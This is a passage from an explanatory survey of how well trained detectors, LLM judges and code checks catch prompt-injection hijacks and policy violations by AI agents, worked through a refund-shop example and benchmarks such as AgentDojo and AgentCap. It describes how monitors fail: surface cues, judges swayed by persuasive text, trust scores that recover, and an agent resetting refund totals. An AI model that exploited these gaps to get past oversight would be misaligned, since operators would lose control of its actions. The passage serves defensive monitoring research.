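Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors trained on AgentDrift against recorded AgentDojo runs. They also trained the same designs on AgentDojo, always testing them on user tasks left out of training. The table shows each detector's AUROC on AgentDojo.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.482 | 0.741 |
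| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. At its training threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of benign traces and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so an alert was not evidence of an attack.

Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 0.075. But unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the failure on AgentDojo. The embedding and text detectors also failed there, even though they worked well with new tools in AgentDrift's held-out domains, where the text detector's AUROC was at least 0.980.

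A more likely reason is that the detectors learned surface cues, which are artifacts of how a benchmark was made that happen to correlate with its labels, such as the wording of AgentDrift's templates. For example, "2026" occurs in 74% of benign training traces and 85% of failed attacks, but in 5% of hijacked traces and none of the hard negatives. A text detector can use the year even though it has nothing to do with whether an agent is hijacked. When Abbasi and colleagues removed all digits, the AUROC changed by at most 0.001, because many other words also correlate with the labels.

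The behavioural detector's main cue, the length of tool results, also seems to come from the generator. In AgentDrift, results are shorter in hijacked traces than in benign ones, even at steps the attack didn't affect. In AgentDojo, they are slightly longer in hijacked traces, so a detector that learned this cue from AgentDrift would tend to rank AgentDojo's benign traces as more suspicious than its hijacked ones.

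AgentDojo also has surface cues. At least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of its hijacked traces and in none of the benign ones, so a simple search for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The same phrases occur in 94.7% of failed attacks. The text detector trained on AgentDojo therefore mostly recognises planted instructions, whether or not the agent followed them. An attacker can partly influence some cues in both benchmarks, so scores on fixed test sets may overstate accuracy against someone trying to avoid detection.

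Mixing several sources in one dataset doesn't solve this problem. Zavrak pooled RAS-Eval with a second benchmark, ATBench, and added 832 sessions from a third source, all benign. One detector's AUROC was 0.917 on RAS-Eval and 0.762 on ATBench, but 0.971 on the pooled data. A detector could classify many of the added sessions correctly just by recognising their source, so Zavrak doesn't treat the higher score as evidence that the detector generalises. Testing transfer requires keeping a whole source out of training.

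### The within-target control

A detector can score poorly on a new benchmark for at least two reasons. It may have learned something in training that doesn't apply to the new data, or its inputs may contain too little information to find violations there, whatever it was trained on. The second column of scores in the table above helps to distinguish these explanations. It shows the results of a within-target control, in which the same detector design is trained and tested on separate parts of the new data.

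Suppose the shop buys a detector trained on another company's traces, and its AUROC on the shop's own sessions is 0.52. The shop labels some sessions, trains a new detector of the same design on part of them and tests it on the rest. If the AUROC is now 0.90, the inputs contain enough information and the original training didn't transfer. If it is 0.55, the shop may need a detector that reads something else, such as refund amounts or approval records, or it may have had too few labelled sessions.

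Abbasi and colleagues counted a poor result as a failure of transfer only if the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.80 within AgentDojo and met some conditions on precision and uncertainty. The sequence, embedding and text detectors met this standard. The behavioural detector, at 0.741, did not, so they concluded that its features were weak on AgentDojo itself. The combined detector missed the cut-off by 0.003, though it passed on a slightly different selection of traces. They completed these rules after seeing the transfer results, so such close decisions deserve little weight. The gaps of 0.26 to 0.48 between the two columns don't depend on the cut-off.

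The control should also test detectors on attacker goals that were absent from training. The test runs described so far had new user tasks, but the attacker's goals could be the same as in training. When Abbasi and colleagues split the hijacked traces by the attacker's goal instead, the behavioural, combined and sequence detectors scored only between 0.645 and 0.719. Some of these detectors' success within AgentDojo had therefore come from recognising attacks with familiar goals. The text detector still scored 0.987, as expected if it was finding the fixed attack phrases.

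These results are strong evidence that the detectors did not transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, but they don't show why, because the tools, tasks, attacks, labels and source of the traces all changed at once. They also cover only one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction. AgentDojo supplied few benign traces, and 81% of its hijacked traces came from a single 2024 version of GPT-4o. The combined detector's result stayed near chance, at 0.486, after the hijacked traces were reweighted to match each model's share of the benign ones.

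### Why other studies found better transfer

TrajAD, which detects procedural errors, did much better on a domain it had not seen. Liu and colleagues trained a version on mathematics, reasoning, programming and web tasks, then tested it on simulated household tasks.

| Version of the detector | Macro-F1 for detection | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |
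| Household tasks held out | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Same model without the extra training | 70.9% | 11.5% |

TrajAD is a fine-tuned language model, so it can read the name of an unfamiliar tool. It also faced an easier kind of change, because the researchers used the same procedure to insert errors in every domain. The detector may have learned general signs of a procedural error, or it may have learned to recognise the procedure that made the errors. Either would produce a good score on a held-out domain, so the test can't distinguish between them. The text detector's success in AgentDrift's held-out domains has the same weakness. Locating the faulty step transferred less well than detection, and the test covered only one of TrajAD's five domains.

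In the available tests, detectors have also lost little performance when the agent's underlying model changed. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, uses 31,264 traces from agents running on six language models. All the agents used the OpenClaw framework and worked on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The anomalies in the traces include ignoring an error and changing data before resolving an ambiguity.

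The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to detect these anomalies. When they excluded all traces of the agent running on gpt-oss-20B from training, the detector's F1 on that agent's test traces was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when they included them. The threshold also seems to have suited the excluded agent, since the detector flagged 16.0% of its test traces, the same share as were labelled anomalous.

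The difference between F1 scores of 0.767 and 0.793 is too small to show that performance fell. The test had 455 traces, of which 73 were anomalous. The published rates imply that the detector caught 56 of the 73, missed 17 and raised 17 false alarms. If it had caught two more and raised two fewer false alarms, its F1 would have been 0.795.

A bigger concern is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, wrote the labels for both training and testing. Its labels matched human labels on 280 of 300 traces, but people had labelled only 25 of the 300 anomalous, so a labeller that always answered "normal" would have matched on 275. The detector's test scores are good evidence that it can reproduce DeepSeek's judgements on traces from another agent, but weaker evidence that it can find real anomalies in them. The team also used the test set to choose training settings, which may have raised the scores.

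Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested both new models and new benchmarks with one design. Their system, Precog-RM, predicts whether an agent will succeed at its task, which is different from whether it breaks a rule. It needs a few labelled runs of each task that it is applied to, usually four successes and four failures. It converts each run to a list of 128 numbers, then averages the successes and the failures separately. A new run gets a probability from its distance to each average:

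P(success) = exp(−d_success) / (exp(−d_success) + exp(−d_failure))

A run at a distance of 1 from the average success and 2 from the average failure gets a 0.73 probability of success. Training teaches the system to convert runs into numbers so that successes and failures are far apart.

The detector's average AUROC on runs from an agent model left out of training was 0.795 after training on runs from one other model and 0.835 after training on runs from two. It was about 0.86 when the training data included runs from the tested model. All the test tasks were new, but they came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks.

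The result was the opposite on new benchmarks. The next table compares training on the tested benchmark, training on one or two other benchmarks, and leaving the same network untrained, with random weights.

| Tested on | Trained on this benchmark | Trained only on others | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.923 | 0.763 to 0.816 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 0.879 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.807 |
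| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.793 | 0.617 to 0.623 | 0.678 |

Training on other benchmarks gave worse results than no training. The network with random weights still works fairly well because the system receives labelled runs of the task, and the text encoder that feeds the network already gives similar runs similar numbers. Gill and colleagues suggest that training on other benchmarks overwrites some of this structure. Training on all three benchmarks together gave 0.908, 0.870 and 0.789, so a single detector can work in several domains if its training data includes them.

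In most of these tests, detectors lost little performance when the method of labelling runs or creating errors stayed the same, and far more when the whole benchmark changed, whether the target was hijacked sessions or task success. OpenClawBench and the new-model tests in *Divergent Paths* changed the agent's model but kept the benchmark and the labelling method. TrajAD's held-out test changed the domain but kept the method of creating errors. MCPShield and the AgentDrift experiments show that even within one benchmark, a detector can depend on tool names that stop being informative when the tools change.

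None of these tests shows a trained violation detector keeping its accuracy on traces from an independent source. The shop therefore probably takes a smaller risk by replacing the model inside its agent than by buying a detector trained on another company's traces, but it should check the detector's threshold in both cases.

The shop could avoid much of this problem by training a detector on its own traces, but it would need labels for them. In another experiment, Zavrak trained a detector with 10% of the labels available for RAS-Eval, which covered roughly 350 sessions, most of them attacks. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.800, compared with 0.944 with all the labels. With 20 violations among 10,000 sessions a month, the shop would need more than a year to collect 300 real violations, even if it found every one.

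## Do judges and rule-based checkers work in new domains?

A detector trained on traces has learned one fixed idea of a violation, so an operator with different rules has to collect new labelled traces. A judge or a rule-based checker receives the rule separately, as text or code, and the operator can change it in a minute. In symbols, the trained detector computes

verdict = f(trace)

while a checker that reads the policy computes

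verdict = g(policy, trace)

If a shop raises its refund limit from $100 to $150, a checker that doesn't read the policy still reflects the old limit, while one that reads the policy receives the new limit. This is a good reason to expect checkers that read the policy to transfer better, but a language model may still apply an unfamiliar rule badly or raise too many false alarms in unfamiliar traffic.

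### A judge with no training on either benchmark

AlignmentCheck compares each action with the user's request rather than with a company policy. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same benchmarks as their trained detectors. The table shows the results under AlignmentCheck's released decision rule, which flags a session if the model flags any step.

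| Benchmark | Language model | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, both versions ranked sessions far better than the detectors trained on AgentDrift, none of which beat chance. This is further evidence that the trained detectors failed because of what they learned from AgentDrift.

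The judge's alerts would still be mostly false if hijacks were rare. In 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, both versions would raise about 18 correct alerts, but the Llama version would raise about 170 false ones and the Claude version about 37. Their AUROCs on AgentDojo are almost the same and don't reflect this difference. The Claude version's precision of 0.320 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because AgentDojo supplied only 392 benign traces. Some of its false alarms were refusals to answer, which the software counts as flags. Without them, its false-positive rate would be 0.028.

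On AgentDrift, the Claude version had the higher false-positive rate, so a shop that chose its language model from the AgentDojo results could get more false alarms than with the other model.

The AgentDojo results may also be too favourable, because Meta had evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. AgentDrift is a cleaner test of the prompt because it came out in September 2026, more than a year after AlignmentCheck. But the Llama version has a different advantage on AgentDrift, because a Llama 3.3 model generated the traces. The Claude version's AUROC of 0.817 on AgentDrift is therefore the estimate least affected by either problem, and it is well above chance but clearly below 0.93.

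The judge also depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every name in AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC fell by 0.091, to 0.765. A language model can interpret a new tool more easily if it is called "issue_store_credit" than if it is called "fn_17".

However, the judge was better than a text detector at ignoring failed attacks. The Llama version flagged 21% of AgentDojo's unsuccessful attacks and the Claude version 6%. The text detector trained within AgentDojo, which mostly recognises planted instructions, flagged 31%.

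### Models that read a written policy

AlignmentCheck has no company policy to apply, so we can learn little from its results about whether a judge can follow a new shop's rules. Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuardBench, which pairs website traces with written policies, to train and test PolicyGuard-4B. They also used it to test seven general safety models from Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma families, which classify text as harmful or harmless.

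Since 42.4% of the pairs are violations, a checker that flagged every pair would have an accuracy of 42.4% and an F1 of 0.595. Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 42.5% and the same F1, so it gave almost no information about which pairs were violations. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing. Its accuracy was 57.5% and its F1 was 0.002, compared with 57.6% and zero for a checker that never flagged a pair. The ShieldGemma models had accuracies of 55% to 57% and F1 scores of at most 0.35. All these models learned to recognise content such as threats and instructions for crime, whereas a refund above the shop's limit is forbidden but not harmful in that sense.

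General-purpose language models did much better without training for the task, if they were large enough. Llama 3.3 70B classified 90.5% of the pairs correctly, and Google's Gemma 3 12B classified 89.6%. PolicyGuard-4B was about as accurate as Llama, at 90.1%, but took 22.5 milliseconds per pair while Llama took 305. The small Qwen model from which Wen and colleagues made PolicyGuard-4B scored only 69.0%, so their training brought a small, fast model to about the accuracy of a much larger one.

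To test how well the detector transfers to new types of website, Wen and colleagues trained five more versions, each without one of the benchmark's five types. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the types used in training and 90.8% on the one left out. Accuracy on the omitted type ranged from 90.2% for maps to 91.7% for shopping.

These small drops are encouraging, but much of the setup was the same across websites. The same agent produced all the traces, GPT-4o drafted all the policies, and one language model generated most of the labels by following human examples. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. A detector that matches the labels about as often as people do may partly be reproducing the labelling model's patterns, which are the same for every type of website.

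### The same checkers on other teams' benchmarks

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on three benchmarks from different teams: PolicyGuardBench; DynaBench, which pairs conversations with custom written policies; and ATBench, in which checkers judge whether a long agent run was unsafe. The detector DynaGuard-4B was trained on data from DynaBench's creators, and UniGuard-0.6B is the paper's own detector. The table shows F1 scores.

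| Checker | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 0.876 | 0.720 | 0.071 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 0.593 | 0.755 | 0.605 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.818 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.619 |

PolicyGuard-4B transferred fairly well to DynaBench, where it came within 0.035 of the detector trained for it. DynaGuard-4B did not transfer to PolicyGuardBench, where its F1 of 0.593 was no better than the 0.595 a checker would get by flagging everything. Both detectors read the policy as text, so that alone is not enough for a detector to transfer. PolicyGuard-4B scored only 0.071 on ATBench, partly because ATBench tests general safety rather than compliance with an operator's rules.

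UniGuard's training data contained no written policies. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a user's request, a conversation and an agent's trace, and trained the model to represent the same case similarly in every form. This raised its F1 on PolicyGuardBench from 0.043 to 0.648, which is only 0.053 higher than flagging everything would score. Adding training data based on PolicyGuardBench's own policies raised F1 there to 0.703, but it hardly helped with the different policies in DynaBench, where F1 rose from 0.749 to 0.753. Pham and colleagues say they don't claim robustness to entirely new domains, tools or policies.

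GPT-5.2, which had no special training, had the highest average F1 of the five checkers, at about 0.75. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.630 on PolicyGuardBench, although Wen and colleagues measured 0.868 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at the same task, so the two teams probably differed in how they prompted the model or interpreted its answers. If so, a judge's accuracy in a new domain depends heavily on details an operator could easily overlook.

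Pham and colleagues also tested whether a confidence threshold transfers. They set it on their own data so that UniGuard would decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases. A version without their extra training on confidence decided only 34% to 42%.

### Airline rules and a held-out mail service

A larger DynaGuard model also had trouble with unfamiliar rules. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested DynaGuard-8B on the airline rules of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, using 1,000 synthetic dialogues and 50 recorded agent traces, half of which broke a rule. It reports that DynaGuard-8B generalised poorly to both sets, although its F1 on DynaBench was 0.731. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model given the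 rules as instructions, was more stable and had the highest F1 on the recorded traces at the checkers' default thresholds.

The researchers' own method looks at a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers that the model computes as it reads a conversation. It works in these steps:

1. GPT-4o writes short examples that follow or break each rule.
2. A language model reads the examples that follow the rules, and the method records the activations from one layer as a vector *x* for each example.
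3. The method calculates the average vector, μ, and a matrix, W, that rescales the vectors so that compliant examples vary by about the same amount in every direction. This rescaling is called whitening.
4. A new conversation gets the score ‖W(*x* − μ)‖, its distance from the average compliant example. A large distance suggests a violation.

This method does not use the policy when it judges a conversation, but it does receive examples written for the new rules. DynaGuard-8B received no airline examples, so the comparison is unequal.

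On the recorded traces, whitening's scores were informative, with an AUROC of 0.87, but the threshold chosen on synthetic examples gave an F1 of only 0.67. Flagging every trace would give the same F1, since 25 of the 50 traces were violations. A new threshold based on about 14 labelled traces raised F1 to 0.86. This gain may be overstated, because Rachmil and colleagues tried up to 50 labelled traces for tuning, as many as the whole test contains, so the tuning and test traces probably overlapped.

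Real agent logs can contain errors that break no rules. In one of the compliant traces, the agent called a tool named "think", which didn't exist. τ-bench recorded an execution error, but the agent had broken none of the airline's rules. Whitening correctly treated the trace as compliant, though a detector that looks for unusual tool calls might have flagged it.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tests transfer by leaving out a complete application. Its small guard model reads the user's task, the earlier steps and the proposed action, then chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. It can also read a short description of the user, so the same action may need confirmation for a cautious user but not for one who has already approved such work.

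Chen and colleagues collected actions from nine working applications, including team chat, health records and password storage. They kept the mail service, Mailu, out of training. They report that their model outperformed general-purpose language models and that its boundaries between executing, asking and refusing stayed stable on Mailu. This is useful evidence about performance in a new application, because email has different tools and risks from a password store. But Mailu is only one application, and the same team used the same 14 patterns to define the labels for all nine. A shop with its own rules for when to ask a customer would be a harder test.

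### Dangers in a fixed string and dangers in the purpose

Hand-written rules need no training data and always give the same answer for the same action, but someone has to anticipate what a violation looks like. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared rules and judges on the same set of actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud accounts. AgentTrust is also the name of Yang's own system, which allows an action, warns about it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

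Yang divides dangerous actions into lexical and semantic threats. A lexical threat contains a fixed string that reveals the danger, such as a command to delete the whole file system or a private key pasted into code. A semantic threat is dangerous because of the action's purpose, destination or scope. For example, an engineer may read a stored password to repair a service, while a thief may use the same command to steal it.

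The held-out test consisted mainly of semantic attacks. The original rules gave the right answer for 48% of the actions, while four judges from two providers scored between 84% and 85%. Yang then used separate development data to write more rules for cloud services and related software, and repeated the test.

| Category | Original rules | With extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 48% | 56% |
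| Data and databases | 29% | 29% |
| Monitoring and logs | 59% | 59% |
| Software packages from outside | 50% | 50% |

The extra rules helped with lexical threats but not with the three categories that depend on purpose. Strong judges scored between 78% and 100% on those categories. Yang concludes that writing more rules can't close the gap.

The measured difference is large, but Yang alone wrote the rules, designed the system and tested both on curated examples. A second person relabelled the held-out actions and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That supports the labels but doesn't show how common each kind of threat is in real use. The rules alone scored 95.4% on another set of 630 actions, which were closer to those Yang had developed the rules for. The 48% therefore reflects the choice of attacks as well as the weakness of rules.

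The theoretical argument is also narrower than Yang suggests. Yang claims that no rule can separate a harmless action from a harmful one that looks the same. But in one of the examples, a command sends usage data either to the company's own server or to an attacker's. The command includes the address, so code could compare it with a list of approved addresses. This check would fail only if the attacker used an approved address, and the guardrail would then have to examine the data being sent.

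By Xiao's argument about identical transcripts, a judge can't tell the two actions apart either if everything it reads is the same for both. To recognise the stolen password, the judge needs to see the engineer's task or an approval record. Its advantage is that it can use such context in any form, while a rule's author has to know in advance which field to check.

Yang also tried to save money by reusing the judge's verdict on the most similar earlier action. For semantic threats, the reused verdict was right only about 58% of the time, because harmless and harmful actions can look almost the same. Showing the judge earlier cases as examples worked better, as long as two judges had agreed on each case. Accuracy on semantic threats rose from 70% to 84%.

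### Exact rules or an understanding of context?

AgentTrust shows that exactness isn't enough to make rules transfer to a new domain, although people who favour rules argue that it is. The rules gave the same answer to the same command in both test sets, but much of the danger in the second set was not in the strings the rules matched. A rule keeps its accuracy in a new domain when its inputs mean the same thing there and contain everything the decision depends on.

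The case for judges is that they understand context. Results on AgentDojo and AgentTrust support this, as does GPT-5.2's performance on three benchmarks. But judges' false-positive rates varied widely with the language model and the data. In an earlier version of AgentTrust, sending every action to a judge raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%.

Suppose the owner of the coffee-machine shop opens a clothes shop and uses the same refund agent, with the same limit of $100 per order. The limit check's calculation doesn't depend on what the shop sells, so the rule can stay the same. The owner only has to confirm that the payment data have the same meaning. If the new payment service records amounts in cents, a $40 refund arrives as 4,000 and the check refuses it, but a single test refund would reveal the mistake.

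The first shop also has a rule that suspicious requests go to a colleague. Its code flags a customer's third refund request in 30 days as suspicious, because few honest people return three coffee machines in a month. In the clothes shop, the code still counts requests accurately, but it flags honest customers who order several sizes and return the ones that don't fit. It also misses someone who wears a $90 dress to a wedding and returns it the next day, because that is the customer's first request. The number of requests is a proxy for suspicious behavior, and it works less well for clothes than for coffee machines.

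A judge could read that the shop sells clothes and that the customer kept one of the sizes, so it would be less likely to flag the honest returns. It couldn't tell whether the dress had been worn unless the agent's records included an inspection. It would also apply its own interpretation of "suspicious", which might differ from the owner's or change with the next version of the language model.

The owner could reasonably keep the cap as code and use a judge for the vaguer rule. Yang tested a similar combination on the 630 actions, in which rules decided first and a judge intervened only when it was confident. The share of dangerous actions missed fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 2.1%. But the right confidence threshold differed between providers, so the owner would have to check it on the shop's own refunds, and again after changing the judge's language model.

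## What must a component do to enforce a limit?

Writing the $100 cap as code makes its results predictable, but the cap limits the agent only if every refund has to pass through that code and the agent can't alter it. Computer security specialists set out similar conditions in 1972 for computers shared by many people.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified information on the same machines, although not every user had clearance for all of it. Reporting for a panel of experts, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that commercial systems could not withstand a user who deliberately tried to take control. The proposed remedy was a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another resource. It has to meet three conditions:

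- It runs on every attempt, and no other route leads around it.
- The people and programs that it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The component needs to be small because testing cannot show that a system is secure. In every case the panel knew of, teams that tried to break into a computer system had succeeded. But as Anderson points out, even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown, because the team might have missed a flaw.

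The table checks the shop's four protections against these conditions.

| Protection | Runs before every refund? | Safe from tampering? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No, it only influences what the model proposes | No, the customer's messages reach the same model and can override it | No, its effect depends on the whole model |
| Anomaly detector | No, it runs after the session | Yes, if the agent can't reach its software | No, nobody can list everything it will miss |
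| Judge | Yes, if software holds back every refund call | Its software may be safe, but the customer's text can sway its verdict | No, it contains a language model |
| Limit check | Yes, for refunds through the payment service | Yes, if the agent can't edit the code or the refund records | Yes, it is a few lines of code |

A persuasive customer changes the judge's input but not how the judge works, so this weakness isn't tampering in the strict sense. The agent also controls the limit check's input, since it supplies the refund amount. But no amount can make the check accept a refund above the cap, whereas some story might lead the judge to approve one.

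The limit check also depends on the systems around it. If the agent has a database tool that can write to order records, it could reset the amount already refunded to zero, and the check would then approve another $100. The check could also approve $120 if two $60 requests arrive together and it reads the old total for both before recording either. The payment service therefore has to read and update the total in one indivisible step.

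### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor which watches a run and can do nothing but halt it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which any violation occurs by a definite point in the run and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. An example is "No refund above $100." The rule "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because a refund that has not arrived yet could still arrive.

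The argument is short:

1. When the monitor makes a decision, it has seen only the steps so far and the one that the agent now proposes.
2. If it halts the run, it rules out every way in which those steps could have continued.
3. A monitor that never halts a run that would have obeyed the rule can therefore halt only when every continuation would break it.
4. To enforce the rule, it must halt every run that breaks it. So every breach must become certain after finitely many steps, which is the definition of a safety property.

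A monitor can enforce a limit only if the limit is a safety property, but it can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can detect a breach of "pay every refund that we owe within 14 days" on day 15, but it can't block the breach, because the passing of time causes it.

A $100 cap on total refunds per order is easy to check. The breach occurs at the refund that takes the total above $100, and the order's payment record contains all the information needed to detect this.

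A daily cap, such as $2,000 across all orders, is also a safety property, but enforcing it takes more memory. The monitor has to keep a total across every session and every copy of the agent, and reset it at an agreed time. A check that looks at one call at a time can't enforce this cap, however strict it is. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) demonstrates this using a gate that scores each request partly on the agent's recent history. Fernandez sent 500 transfer requests, each acceptable by itself, to this gate and to a checker with the same scoring but no history. The checker approved all 500. The gate let two go ahead without review, then escalated requests for review, and later refused requests outright. Fernandez built the test around this difference, so it illustrates the problem clearly but doesn't measure how often it matters.

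"Refund only when reasonable" is harder for another reason. An unreasonable refund breaches the limit after finitely many steps, but the monitor can't detect the breach from the trace, either because nobody has defined "reasonable" or because the trace lacks a fact, such as whether the coffee machine was really broken.

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) give a mathematical account of when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. A guard that is missing facts has to give the same answer in all situations that look the same to it. Alglave and Cousot prove that if the guard must never accept a forbidden action, it can accept only actions that are permitted in every situation matching what it observes.

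The paper's example is an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft form, and she then edits a required field. If the guard reads only one service, and that service's output is the same before and after the edit, the guard must accept both versions or refuse both. If it also reads a second service that reports edits, the guard can accept one version and refuse the other.

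If the shop's guard can't read supervisors' approvals, it has to refuse every $400 refund. If it can read them, the shop could replace "refund only when reasonable" with "refund above $100 only with a recorded approval", which code can enforce. A supervisor would then decide whether each larger refund is reasonable.

### From single decisions to whole runs

Alglave and Cousot also prove when a guard that makes sound decisions on single actions keeps a whole run within the rules. A run complies if the policy allows every action that the system itself takes. The theorem guarantees this under three conditions:

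- The guard accepts an action only if it passes a stated set of checks. These cover whether the action's claims have support, the evidence is current, the necessary authority exists and the effect is permitted.
- The policy allows every action that passes those checks.
- The record of each step agrees with what the component really did.

Under this definition, only an action by the system can begin a violation, so the guard always has a chance to stop it. The guard cannot control users' actions or changes in the outside world, and the guarantee does not cover them.

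The shop could fail any of the conditions even if its code looks correct. A bug might make the guard accept refunds on gift orders without checking them. The check might be weaker than the rule, for example if it tests each call separately when the limit applies to the whole order. Or the payment service might time out, retry and pay a $90 refund twice while recording it once, so that the customer receives $180 when the check approved only $90.

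The theorem can hold for a useless guard, because a guard that refuses every action never lets a violation through. For the guard to block no permitted actions, the converse must also hold, meaning that every action the policy allows must pass the checks.

### When a detector changes the agent's authority

A detector can't serve as a reference monitor, but its output can change what a gate will permit. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system of this kind, in which the agent has no standing permission to use its tools. Each call goes through these steps:

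1. The agent proposes the call and declares a purpose from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the agent's trust score, whether it has the required earlier permissions, and whether the new permission would form a forbidden combination with others. It also checks that sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support in trusted information.
3. If every check passes, the engine issues a capability, a signed token for that action and resource. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
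4. A gateway verifies the token before it passes the call to the tool.

The published policy language limits the number of calls but has no field for an amount of money, so the shop would still need its payment service to check the limit.

The trust score *t* lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. It changes after each outcome:

after an anomaly: *t*′ = 0.7 × *t*

after a normal outcome: *t*′ = *t* + 0.01 × (1 − *t*)

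| Anomalies in a row | Trust | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | None |
| 1 | 0.560 | The agent keeps its write access |
| 2 | 0.392 | The agent loses its write access |
| 3 | 0.274 | The agent loses all its permissions, and AgentCap isolates it |

An individual permission can require more trust. The sample policy requires trust of at least 0.8 for sending money, so a single anomaly would block new payments. Trust recovers slowly because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to 1. An agent at 0.560 needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. An agent that had 79 normal outcomes after every anomaly would never lose its general write access.

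Until the score falls far enough, only the permissions already granted limit the damage. Suppose a fraudster persuades the shop's agent to refund $90 on one order after another, with a false story each time. Every refund is within the limit, so the gate allows it. A detector examines each refund after payment, and the agent loses write access after the second alert. If the detector's errors are independent, the average number of bad refunds by then is 2 divided by its recall.

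| Detector's recall | Average number of bad refunds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 4 | $360 |
| 0.1 | 20 | $1,800 |

These figures exclude recovery of the trust score. Each bad refund that the detector misses counts as a normal outcome and raises the agent's trust, so recovery makes the losses larger when recall is low. At a recall of 1%, the score could often recover fully between alerts. A daily cap of $500 would limit the day's loss to $500 at any recall.

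AgentCap also counts the gate's refusals as anomalies. Suppose planted text makes the agent try three times to send money to an account that appears nowhere in trusted information. The gate refuses all three payments, the trust score falls to 0.274, and AgentCap isolates the agent. The gate had already stopped those payments, and it would refuse any repeats without the score. The score therefore adds protection only if the agent would next have done something harmful that the gate permits, such as paying an undeserved $90 refund. AgentCap could also isolate an honest agent that asks three times for a permission before completing the required earlier step.

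Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and isolation took one to ten anomalies. These numbers follow from the formula, since isolation occurs as soon as 0.8 × (1 − decay)ⁿ falls below the lower threshold, where *n* is the number of consecutive anomalies. Each trial also included one legitimate request, which AgentCap approved, but this is little evidence of how often honest agents would lose access over weeks of work.

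In the developers' tests on AgentDojo, the system as a whole reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks only aimed to make the agent write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't label a field as untrusted. The gate applied its rules correctly in those cases, but the rules were weaker than the operator wanted. Suresh and Gao don't attribute any of these results to the trust score specifically.

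Rules can also be too strict. AgentCap's policy analyser found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer under the sample customer-service policy, because the permissions an agent needed first conflicted with the rules on which permissions it could not hold together.

### Other ways to count trouble

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, examine TRAP, a rule that responds to how fast an agent's condition worsens. It combines three signals into a readiness score:

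readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The readiness score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. TRAP raises the level by one after three consecutive readings clearly above the current level's range. It lowers the level only if readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval. For example, if an agent at level 3 drops from a readiness of 0.55 to 0.23 in one interval, it goes straight to level 1. If the same drop happens over four intervals, at 0.08 each, the agent stays at level 3 because no single drop exceeds 0.10.

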